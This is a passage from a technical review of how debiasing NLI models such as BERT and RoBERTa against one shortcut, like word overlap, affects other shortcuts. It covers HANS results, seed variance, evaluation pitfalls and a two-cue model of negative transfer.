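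Liu and colleagues also tested the models on four NLI datasets that don't target a particular shortcut (RTE, SICK, SciTail and a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark). The average score fell for all six debiased models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. If removing a shortcut had improved BERT's general understanding of the task, some of that improvement should have appeared in these scores.

### Extra training on pairs that break a shortcut

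All six of those models learned from the same data under a different loss. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *SMoA*, changed the data instead. (The Lius who lead the two studies are different people.) Their paper is mainly about removing several shortcuts together, but as a comparison they trained three models on one kind of corrective data each. They started from RoBERTa-base, already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and continued training all of its parameters on one of these sets:

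- 40,500 MultiNLI pairs that a larger RoBERTa model got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis
- 3,261 pairs from the training portion of HANS
- 37,065 MultiNLI pairs that contain no giveaway words, where a giveaway word is one that goes with a single label at least 38.5% of the time

HANS has only two labels, so they used another model to split the non-entailment pairs into neutral and contradiction, and discarded any that it misclassified as entailment. The table again shows changes from the baseline, with targeted tests in bold. The stress score averages the overlap, negation, length and spelling-error tests.

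| Test | Baseline | Hypothesis-hard pairs | HANS pairs | Pairs without giveaway words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 75.9 | **−0.8** | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| *HypoNLI* | 79.5 | **+6.5** | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| HANS | 71.5 | +3.1 | **+15.7** | +4.0 |
| Lexically misleading | 71.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 | **+0.3** |
| Lexical inference | 89.3 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Swap | 85.0 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Stress tests | 72.4 | −5.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
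| MultiNLI | 87.4 | −3.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

Training on HANS pairs raised the HANS score from 71.5% to 87.3% but lowered the scores on all six other challenge tests, with the biggest loss on hard SNLI (75.9% to 72.7%). The average over the seven tests still rose by 1.2 points because the HANS gain was larger than the six losses combined, so the average alone would make the model look more robust.

Even the large gain overstates the model's improvement, because the training and test portions of HANS share templates. The model trained on the same sentence patterns it was tested on, with different nouns and verbs. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding by McCoy's group that training on HANS pairs helped on a separate word-overlap test, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS.

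The hypothesis-hard pairs had more mixed effects. They raised *HypoNLI* by 6.5 points and HANS by 3.1, but lowered the stress tests by 5.1 points and MultiNLI by 3.5. They also did not help on hard SNLI, which is supposed to measure the same shortcut as *HypoNLI*. One explanation is that the model learned to treat MultiNLI's cues as evidence against the labels they usually accompany, a danger that Gururangan and colleagues saw in filtered training data. Such a model would do well on *HypoNLI*, where MultiNLI's own phrases suggest the wrong label, but gain much less on SNLI, which has somewhat different cues. It would also do worse on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, as this one did.

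The pairs without giveaway words were aimed at the lexically misleading subset but added only 0.3 points there, while the hypothesis-hard pairs added 2.6. *SMoA* describes this result as surprising. The pairs without giveaway words helped more on HANS, adding 4.0 points.

Across the two experiments, which used different models and methods, training against overlap lowered scores on the hypothesis-only tests in all six comparisons, while training against hypothesis cues never lowered HANS scores.

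The evidence for the second half of that pattern is weaker. All three corrective sets raised HANS scores, including two unrelated to overlap, so some of the gain may come from further training of any kind. The *SMoA* comparison doesn't include a model trained on another 40,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, which would have settled the question.

### Rewriting the training sentences

In the *Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues also tried four automatic ways of doubling the MultiNLI training set. They swapped the premise and hypothesis, translated the hypothesis into German and back, replaced words in the hypothesis with synonyms, or replaced them with words that BERT-large predicted for the gap. Human annotators agreed with 82% of the labels after synonym replacement and 88% after replacement with BERT-large's predictions.

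| Test | Baseline | Swapped pairs | Paraphrases | Synonyms | Predicted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| *HypoNLI* | 73.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| HANS | 63.8 | −0.3 | +2.7 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Lexically misleading | 65.4 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Swap | 82.6 | +4.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
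| Stress tests | 63.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Both hypothesis-only scores fell with swapping, although Liu and colleagues had suggested it as a possible remedy for the hypothesis-only shortcut. The gains were mainly on the swap test (4.2 points), which has the same format as the new training pairs, and on the stress tests (3.0 points).

Some of those gains may have come from BERT-base imitating a stronger model. An ensemble of RoBERTa-large models trained on four NLI datasets labelled the swapped entailment and neutral pairs, which make up roughly two thirds of the new data. An ensemble of three such models scores 89.2% on the swap test and 72.5% on the stress tests, well above BERT-base on both. Utama and colleagues gained about 3 points on HANS from a teacher model alone.

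Paraphrasing had the mildest side effects. It raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered only the hard SNLI score, by 0.1. A paraphrased hypothesis usually shares fewer words with its premise, so the new data contain more entailments with low overlap, which may be why the HANS score rose. Synonym replacement lowered scores on HANS and both hypothesis-only tests, and its noisy labels probably contributed.

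None of the four hurt accuracy on MultiNLI, but all four lowered the average on the general datasets, by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

### Results from other experiments

The strongest case for positive transfer comes from He and colleagues, who trained BERT with product of experts against a hypothesis-only model and then tested it on HANS. Their F1 scores convert to an overall accuracy of about 67%, up from 52% for ordinary BERT. Training against a bias-only model with overlap, negation and length features, which should suit HANS much better, gave about 69%. On non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap part, BERT got about 69% correct with hypothesis-only debiasing, 62% with feature-based debiasing, and 4% with none.

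In the *Empirical Study*, the same kind of debiasing left the HANS score unchanged at 63.8%. The two results appear to conflict because He and colleagues' ordinary model scored only 52%, but the debiased models finished within a few points of each other. HANS scores are known to vary widely between training runs. He and colleagues also trained their debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, so longer training could explain part of the improvement.

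Their stress-test results are less encouraging. The model debiased with overlap, negation and length features did far better than ordinary BERT on HANS, but its F1 score for entailment on the word-overlap stress test fell from 19.2 to 15.0. That test lowers the overlap in true entailments. A model can therefore improve on HANS by predicting entailment less often when overlap is high, and still miss entailments when overlap is low. On the length test, its F1 score fell for all three labels, even though length was one of the features used to debias it.

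The effect also depends on the base model, as Moosavi and colleagues suspected. Hypothesis-only debiasing raised the entailment score on the word-overlap stress test from 19.2 to 27.5 for BERT and from 27.6 to 37.5 for ESIM, but lowered it from 46.7 to 41.6 for Decomposable Attention.

Unlike the other studies, Zhou and Bansal found that targeting the single-word shortcut reduced accuracy on tests for the overlap shortcut. They attached adversaries to a recurrent network's word vectors so that single words would no longer reveal the label, then tested the network on natural MultiNLI pairs. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 49.5% on pairs where a word such as "not" or "never" wrongly suggests contradiction, but fell from 58.5% to 56.2% on pairs where high word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. Two variants of the adversary showed the same pattern, with gains of 1.1 and 2.0 points and losses of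 4.0 and 3.0. All three versions also lost more than two points on MultiNLI, so the adversaries may have removed useful information about the words.

Their other method helped with both shortcuts. They trained a side network on the words of both sentences without their order, and made the main model's output independent of what the side network could produce. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% on examples with misleading contradiction words and from 59.4% to 69.3% on examples with misleading overlap, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 1.4 points. The side network could use both giveaway words and overlap, so this is closer to removing two shortcuts at once than to transfer from one to the other.

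### Transfer within a single shortcut

Removing one form of a shortcut often transfers only partly to other forms of the same shortcut. Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI and added 1,215 pairs of original and swapped sentences to the training set as non-entailments. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They trained BERT on the enlarged set 15 times and compared it with 100 runs of ordinary BERT. The table gives mean accuracy on HANS, in percent, before and after the pairs were added.

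| HANS rule | Non-entailment pairs | Entailment pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28 → 73 | 96 → 77 | 62 → 75 |
| Subsequence | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| Constituent | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 58 |

Within the lexical overlap part, the training carried over to constructions that weren't in the new data. Accuracy on non-entailments with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, which suggests that BERT already had some knowledge of syntax and had learned to use it. Accuracy on passives remained low, at 13%. For the subsequence rule, most of the apparent gain came from the model answering non-entailment more often, since it lost nearly as much accuracy on entailments as it gained on non-entailments. MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

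Zhou and Bansal saw even less transfer from artificial pairs. When they added 500 artificial training pairs with meaningless phrases like those in the negation stress test, accuracy on the difficult part of that test rose from 38.7% to 65.8%. Accuracy on natural pairs with misleading contradiction words stayed at 45.7%, and adding 50,000 artificial pairs raised it only to 47.1%.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested how far a model could generalize a specific kind of inference. In some of their sentence pairs, the inference depends on a verb like "lend". If the allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it doesn't follow that they have promised to lend Italy. BERT trained on MultiNLI got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions, as a model that relies on word overlap would. After another 4,000 training examples, it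 got about 90% of the contradictions right. But a model trained on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences.

Training on number comparisons generalized worse than training on verbs. A model trained on pairs with numbers from 30 to 49 stayed below 70% accuracy on other ranges, even after 20,000 examples. MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 2 points after training on verbs and by up to 6.5 points after training on numbers.

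Neither Min and colleagues nor Rozen and colleagues tested for hypothesis-only cues, so their results can't confirm the losses in the *Empirical Study*. But their results do make broad positive transfer seem less likely, because if learning about one kind of misleading overlap often fails to help with another, there is little reason to expect it to help with giveaway words.

Removing a shortcut from the training data may not remove it from the model. Moosavi and colleagues studied SWAG, a dataset in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. A classifier that used only overlap features scored 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% on MultiNLI. They then replaced one wrong continuation in each question with a sentence that closely resembled the premise, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". Pretrained models fine-tuned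 on SWAG scored below chance on these questions, although choosing the option with the most overlap would not have helped them on the SWAG training data.

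## How reliable the cross-shortcut comparisons are

Many of the off-target changes in these comparisons are only a point or two, so they may be noise. Retraining the same model on the same data can change its HANS score by more than that.

### Scores that change with the random seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS examples where the lexical overlap rule wrongly predicts entailment, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that just swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

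Scores on the other parts of HANS varied much less, and these non-entailments are only a sixth of the test. The overall HANS score therefore has a standard deviation of two to three points, depending on how strongly the scores on the parts are correlated.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found a smaller spread. They trained each model ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI combined. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 1.5 points on HANS, 0.4 on hard SNLI, 0.3 on the length stress test and 0.2 on matched MultiNLI.

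They also worked out why HANS is so unstable. Accuracy is the average of N outcomes C_i, each 1 if the model gets pair i right and 0 if it doesn't, so its variance over training runs has two parts:

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σ_i Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

The first part comes from pairs whose outcomes change separately, and the second from pairs whose outcomes change together. If the outcomes of HANS pairs changed separately, BERT's standard deviation would be 0.10 points instead of 1.51. Pairs made from one template have the same structure, and a run that gets one right tends to get the others right too. With 30,000 pairs, HANS scores are only about as stable as they would be with 130 unrelated ones.

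The runs may also have learned different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 BERT runs split into nearly the same two groups whether they are sorted by lexical overlap score or by the region of low training loss where they ended up. One group uses syntax with some success, and the other treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The median of three runs could come from either group.

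Pretraining adds more variation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared five BERT-large models that differed only in their pretraining seed, each fine-tuned 20 times. Scores on HANS and the stress tests differed systematically between the five models. A debiasing result from one set of pretrained weights may therefore not hold for another set made in the same way.

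Debiased models can be less stable across training runs than ordinary ones. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained each kind six times. On HANS entailments, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for ordinary BERT and 8.1 for a product-of-experts version whose bias-only model was a very small network. Clark and colleagues had suspected that combining models made the instability worse.

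### Which changes exceed the spread

Liu and colleagues reported medians of three runs without their spread, so the table uses the spreads that Zhou and colleagues found for BERT-base. The *HypoNLI* spread is an estimate, scaled up from hard SNLI because *HypoNLI* has about a ninth as many pairs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference between two such medians has a standard deviation about 0.95 times that of a single run. A difference of more than two of these standard deviations would occur only about one time in twenty if only the seed changed. The table applies this threshold to Liu and colleagues' six debiased models. Where it lists two changes together, the first is for reweighting and the second is for product of experts.

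| Test | Standard deviation of one run | Threshold | Changes above it | Changes at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 1.5 | 2.9 | Overlap (+5.4, +7.2); length (−6.9, −4.3) | Hypothesis-only (+1.9, 0.0) |
| Hard SNLI | 0.4 | 0.8 | Overlap, reweighting (−1.3) | Overlap, product of experts (−0.8); hypothesis-only (+0.4, −0.4); length (+0.4, +0.1) |
| *HypoNLI* | about 1.2 | 2.2 | Overlap (−3.3, −3.8) | Hypothesis-only (+0.8, −0.9); length (+1.3, −0.6) |
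| Length | 0.3 | 0.6 | Hypothesis-only, product of experts (−1.1) | Length (+0.4, +0.5); overlap (+0.1, −0.5); hypothesis-only, reweighting (−0.6) |

The main negative result, that overlap debiasing lowers accuracy on hypothesis-only tests, mostly holds up. Both drops on *HypoNLI* exceed the threshold, and so does one of the two on hard SNLI. Of the other four debiased models, some scored above the baseline on *HypoNLI* and some below, so the baseline score wasn't unusually high by chance.

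The size of the loss is much less certain. *HypoNLI* is so small that a score near 74% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of pairs alone, although comparing models on the same pairs removes some of that error. Liu and colleagues' full results also include 48 comparisons, and about two should pass a threshold like this by chance.

The 1.9-point gain on HANS from hypothesis-only reweighting, the clearest sign of positive transfer, is within the spread. The length-debiased models' gains on the length test are also within the spread, so there is no good evidence that the training removed the length shortcut. Their losses on HANS exceed the threshold. But with the wider spread from the 100 BERT runs, the threshold would be between four and six points, and the smaller of those losses might not exceed it.

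In the *SMoA* experiments, extra training on HANS pairs lowered RoBERTa-base's score on hard SNLI by 3.2 points, about ten times the standard deviation that Zhou and colleagues found for that model. The HANS gains of 3.1 and 4.0 points from data unrelated to overlap are harder to judge, because estimates of RoBERTa-base's standard deviation on HANS differ. Zhou and colleagues found 1.0 over ten runs, while *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) found 3.4 over three.

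Seed noise can't explain He and colleagues' gain of about 15 points on HANS. Their longer training may explain some of it, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs significantly improved its HANS scores in every setting. But Rajaee and colleagues saw little benefit from training for 20 epochs, with BERT's score rising from 63.9% to 65.8% and RoBERTa's falling from 73.3% to 73.0%.

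### What correlations between tests can show

If two tests measure related abilities, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Liu and colleagues checked this by calculating the Pearson correlation between scores on every pair of tests across 30 runs, three for each of ten models. They reported that HANS correlated more with the lexically misleading subset and the swap test than with other tests, and less with the lexical inference test. They attributed this to HANS, the lexically misleading subset and the swap test all depending on relations between the two sentences.

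The models' median scores separate the tests less clearly. Across the ten models, HANS scores correlate at 0.92 with the lexically misleading subset, 0.89 with the swap test, 0.94 with hard SNLI and 0.84 with lexical inference. They also correlate at 0.94 with ordinary MultiNLI accuracy.

All these figures are high because the models differ so much in overall strength. They range from recurrent and other older networks that score about 70% on MultiNLI to RoBERTa-large at 89.9%. A stronger model does better on nearly every test, so any two tests will correlate across this group even if they measure unrelated abilities.

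HANS and *HypoNLI* show how misleading this can be. The correlation between their scores across the ten models is 0.90. After a linear adjustment for MultiNLI accuracy it is −0.49, though with only ten models that could easily be chance. Across ordinary BERT and its six debiased versions, which are much closer in strength, the correlation is −0.81. This is another way to describe the trade-off in Liu and colleagues' results, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would expect a model that improved on one test to improve on the other.

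Repeated runs of a single model avoid most of this problem. In the 100 BERT-large runs from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, rank correlations between HANS and the stress tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2. The 0.2 was with the word-overlap stress test, which is low for two tests that supposedly target the same shortcut. The word-overlap and negation stress tests correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.4 to 0.5, presumably because both add an irrelevant statement to the hypothesis. None of the tests was a hypothesis-only hard subset, so the runs don't show how HANS relates to those.

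Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, followed larger models through fine-tuning. They trained OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, and tested them repeatedly along the way on seven other datasets, including HANS. For each dataset they predicted the score from accuracy on the training task, then correlated what was left over:

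e_t = s_t − f(a_t)

At checkpoint t, a_t is accuracy on the training task and s_t is the score on the other dataset. A fitted curve f predicts s_t from a_t, and the residual is s_t − f(a_t). If the residuals for two datasets rise and fall together, overall progress in training isn't the reason.

Boglioni and colleagues found that two datasets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and that the correlations weren't stronger in larger models. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since several of the models scored barely above chance on HANS. Still, the results don't support the idea that the relationship between two tests carries over from one model to the next.

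### The low end of the overlap scale

Rajaee and colleagues showed that the term "overlap shortcut" covers two different biases. HANS tests whether a model wrongly predicts entailment when overlap is complete. Rajaee and colleagues asked whether models also predict non-entailment too readily when overlap is low, which they call the reverse bias.

They measured overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" with no overlap. They combined all the SNLI pairs into one test set, sorted it into seven bins from no overlap to full overlap, and merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI with three seeds each. The table gives the models' mean accuracy, in percent, for four of the bins.

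| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The familiar shortcut of predicting entailment from overlap appears only when overlap is full. In the next-highest overlap bin, BERT labels 83% of non-entailments correctly. The opposite error, labeling entailments as non-entailments, grows gradually and affects a wider range of pairs.

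They then tried three debiasing methods: fine-tuning for 20 epochs, extra training on about 66,000 "forgettable" pairs, and product of experts with a small network, TinyBERT, as the bias-only model. Forgettable pairs are those that a simple bag-of-words model never learned, or learned and then forgot. The next table gives HANS accuracy in percent, separately for entailment and non-entailment pairs.

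| Training | BERT, all | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
| 20 epochs | 65.8 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 97.8 | 48.2 |
| Forgettable pairs | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 66.9 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 71.4 |

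On the SNLI bins, the methods helped with non-entailments at full overlap, and product of experts helped most. At low overlap, the debiased models missed entailments about as often as before, and sometimes more often. This fits He and colleagues' result on the word-overlap stress test, where debiasing with overlap features lowered the entailment score.

The product-of-experts result for BERT also shows why total HANS scores are a poor way to judge whether a change is noise. The total rose by only 3 points, which is near the largest change that different random seeds could produce. But accuracy rose by 33 points on non-entailments and fell by 27 on entailments, so the model's behavior had changed a great deal.

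The debiasing methods fail on low-overlap entailments, but the cause is less clear. Low accuracy on these pairs doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut, because they often depend on knowing that one phrase means the same as another, which is hard even for a model that uses no shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI has some wrong labels, especially among unusual pairs like these.

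They also tested where the HANS gains came from. Removing the 782 non-entailments with full overlap from the forgettable pairs lowered BERT's HANS score from 73.8% to 71.7% and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. Removing the 1,801 entailments with less than 20% overlap made no real difference to either. The gains don't depend much on examples that directly contradict the shortcut, so a higher HANS score doesn't show that a method has taught the model to distrust overlap in general.

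The overlap shortcut seems to come from fine-tuning. When prompted to fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" without any NLI training, BERT got 57.5% of HANS entailments and 53.1% of non-entailments right. After fine-tuning on a sample of size 32, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. Balancing the training samples by overlap helped somewhat, but results varied widely between runs. These experiments used HANS, so they don't show whether the low-overlap error also comes from fine-tuning.

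### Choosing settings on the challenge set

Debiasing methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that are hard to choose well using the standard development set, because models that use the shortcut score well on it. Clark and colleagues tuned their learned-mixin penalty on the test sets and chose a strength of 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for a question-answering test, so the choice depended on the test.

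Zhou and colleagues measured how much checkpoint selection alone can raise scores. They trained ordinary BERT with no debiasing, used 80% of each challenge set to choose the best checkpoint, and tested on the other 20%. Compared with choosing on MultiNLI, this raised the HANS score from 61.6% to 64.3% and the word-overlap stress score from 59.9% to 66.0%, but the Hard SNLI score only from 80.9% to 81.0%. A researcher who tunes on HANS can therefore report a gain of almost three points that does not come from debiasing, without a similar gain in the hypothesis-only scores. That would exaggerate the contrast between targeted and off-target results.

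Tuning on a test where the shortcut always fails can also favor models that have learned to reverse the shortcut. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) documents this in visual question answering, on a benchmark where answers that are common in training are rare in the test set. Many published methods had used the test set for model selection, and a method that answered at random beat the best of them on some question types. The hypothesis-only hard subsets have a similar weakness.

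*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes a better procedure. It tunes its settings on 4,400 hard pairs from the matched MultiNLI set, runs the hypothesis-only test on another 4,400 from the mismatched set, and evaluates on HANS without retuning. Liu and colleagues chose their models on the ordinary MultiNLI development set, so model selection doesn't explain their HANS gains.

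### Merging neutral and contradiction

Scoring a three-label model on HANS also requires deciding whether to merge neutral and contradiction before or after picking the model's top label. They are usually merged after, as *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does for Llama-2-7B.

Suppose a model gives a non-entailment pair probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. It gets the pair wrong because entailment is its top label, even though neutral and contradiction would both count as correct and together have a probability of 0.60. Adding those two probabilities before choosing a label would make the same output correct. Debiasing often lowers a model's confidence in entailment, and when the probabilities are this close, a small drop can change whether the answer counts as correct.

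The scoring rules also differ between tests, so one change in behavior can look like a gain on one test and a loss on another. A model that answered neutral to everything would score 50% on HANS and zero on the lexical inference test, which accepts only entailment and contradiction. It would get about two thirds right on the swap test, where entailment and neutral both count as "not contradiction". Confusing neutral with contradiction doesn't affect HANS scores, but it lowers scores on the hypothesis-only tests. Some of the drop in accuracy that overlap debiasing causes on those tests could come from this confusion. Liu and colleagues' total scores don't separate it from other errors.

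### What a sound experiment would report

A convincing comparison needs more runs than most of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change on HANS at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 9 runs each of the ordinary and the debiased model if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. It needs about 19 of each if the standard deviation is 2.2 points, as Rajaee and colleagues found for BERT with product of experts. Three runs of each are enough to detect a one-point change on hard SNLI. A study should report the mean and spread for both models, and ideally repeat the comparison from a second set of pretrained weights.

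The ordinary model should train for as many epochs as the debiased one, and if the method adds training pairs, a control model should get the same number of ordinary pairs. Researchers should fix every setting before they look at the off-target tests, and keep the pairs they tune on separate from the pairs they report results on.

HANS results should list entailments and non-entailments separately for each of the three rules, alongside results on entailments with low word overlap. For three-label tests, a table of correct labels against predicted labels would show whether a lower score comes from more reliance on hypothesis cues or from a general shift toward one answer. If the score on the targeted shortcut's test hasn't improved by more than the spread across seeds, the experiment can't show what removing that shortcut does to the others.

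## Why removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another

A model trained to avoid one shortcut can start following another, even if it learns nothing new about the second shortcut during that training. A made-up example with two cues shows how this happens.

### An illustration with two cues

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and every example contains two cues. Cue A suggests the correct label 90% of the time and cue B 80% of the time. They are independent given the label, so whether A is right on an example has no bearing on whether B is. An average 100 training examples then divide as follows:

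| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 2 |

The cues disagree on 26 examples, and A is right on 18 of those. A model with only these two cues will therefore learn to follow A every time, scoring 90%, and B will never change the model's answer.

Reweighting the data against A leaves B to determine every prediction. A bias-only model that sees only A gives a probability of 0.9 to the label A suggests, so examples where A is right get a weight of 0.1 and the others get 0.9. The 90 examples where A is right then have a total weight of 9, as do the 10 where it is wrong, so A no longer helps predict the label. The examples where B is right have a weight of 72 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.9 = 14.4 out of 18, or 80%, the same share as before.

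| Test data | Ordinary model | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 90% | 80% |
| A always misleads, B is 80% right | 0% | 80% |
| B always misleads, A is 90% right | 90% | 0% |

A researcher who ran only the targeted test, in the second row, would report a gain of 80 points.

B gives odds of 4 to 1 in both the original and the reweighted training data, so the reweighted model doesn't give B more weight than the data supports. A's odds of 9 to 1 outweighed B's in the original data, but they no longer do so after reweighting.

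Product of experts has the same effect. With two labels, y and z, reweighting multiplies the odds of y against z by (1 − b_y)/(1 − b_z). Since b_y and b_z sum to 1, this equals b_z/b_y, the same factor as in product of experts. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two methods would therefore produce the same classifier on any two-label task, but they differ when there are three labels.

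### When the cues are associated

Clark and colleagues warn that assuming independence will often be too strong. Suppose A and B are still right 90% and 80% of the time overall, but B's accuracy depends on whether A is right. Reweighting gives the examples where A is right the same total weight as those where it is wrong, so B's accuracy in the reweighted data is the unweighted average of its accuracy in the two groups.

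If shortcut B is right in 85% of cases where shortcut A is right and 35% of cases where A is wrong, reweighting the data to remove A lowers B's accuracy to 60%. If the figures are instead 78% and 98%, the same reweighting raises B's accuracy to 88%.

To calculate test scores, we assume that the model also uses its understanding of the sentences, which points to the correct label 75% of the time, independently of both cues. In the test below, B always points to the wrong label and A points to the right one half the time, as might happen on a challenge set built without A in mind.

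| B right when A is right | B right when A is wrong | B's accuracy after reweighting | Ordinary model's score | Reweighted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 85% | 35% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 78% | 98% | 88% | 37.5% | 0% |

The middle row is positive transfer. B has become weaker evidence than the model's representation of the sentences' meaning, so the model relies on that representation instead. The other two rows are negative transfer, which can occur even when the cues are not associated, as in the first row.

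A researcher could test which row describes MultiNLI by running a hypothesis-only classifier on the pairs that the overlap model gets wrong. The last row is plausible because an easy way to write a contradiction that shares most of its words with the premise is to copy the premise and add "not". In such pairs, negation reliably indicates contradiction even though the high overlap suggests entailment. The losses on hypothesis-only tests after overlap debiasing would fit either the first row or the last.

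### The missing counterweight

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the general rule for any number of shortcuts that are independent given the label. The strength of a cue that is right with probability ρ is its log odds:

s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Take a group of examples in which the genuine evidence, with strength s_c, points to the correct label, while some shortcuts help and others mislead. The model gets the group right if this margin is positive:

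M = s_c + (strengths of the helpful shortcuts) − (strengths of the misleading ones)

M includes only the shortcuts that the model still uses. Removing a helpful shortcut j lowers M by s_j, so the model starts getting the group wrong exactly when 0 < M ≤ s_j. In the illustration with independent cues, the strengths are 1.10 for understanding, 2.20 for A and 1.39 for B. When only B misleads, M is 1.10 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 1.91. Removing A lowers M to −0.29, so the model's right answers become wrong.

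Under the same rule, removing any shortcut raises the lowest margin, which is on examples where every shortcut misleads. Debiasing against one shortcut can therefore improve the worst case while harming performance on other examples. Image classification researchers call that harm the Whac-a-Mole effect.

Alavi removes a shortcut by randomizing it in the training data instead of reweighting the data, but both methods make the shortcut uninformative in the independent case. The predictions were fairly accurate for neural networks. In one experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added marks, such as a colored border, each matching the label 95% of the time. When training removed a mark that had been helping while another mark was still misleading the networks, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

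The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, with bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark hinted at the label. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, to 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

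The two experiments probably differ largely because of how well their networks could use the genuine evidence. The bird classifier started from a network pretrained on a large set of photographs. The cat and dog networks started from scratch and could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals themselves, so they relied on whichever marks were left.

Partly removing a shortcut may do less harm than removing it completely. In simulations that randomized the shortcut in half the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses appeared, because the model still used that shortcut to some extent.

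### Six controlled tasks

Natural NLI data make this mechanism hard to test, since nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks in which they controlled the cues themselves. Each task has two labels and a pair of inputs. Three use pairs of ten-number sequences:

- **Greater number:** is the first number in one sequence greater than the first in the other?
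- **Sum numbers:** is the sum of the first five numbers greater?
- **Factorization:** is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three tasks use English sentences. In lexical inference, the task is to decide whether two words are synonyms or antonyms inside a fixed sentence frame ("What the group hate most is the sickness"). In logical inference, it is to decide whether a long string of names joined by "and" and "or" is true of a given list of people walking down a street. In commonsense inference, it is to decide who a pronoun refers to, as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders."

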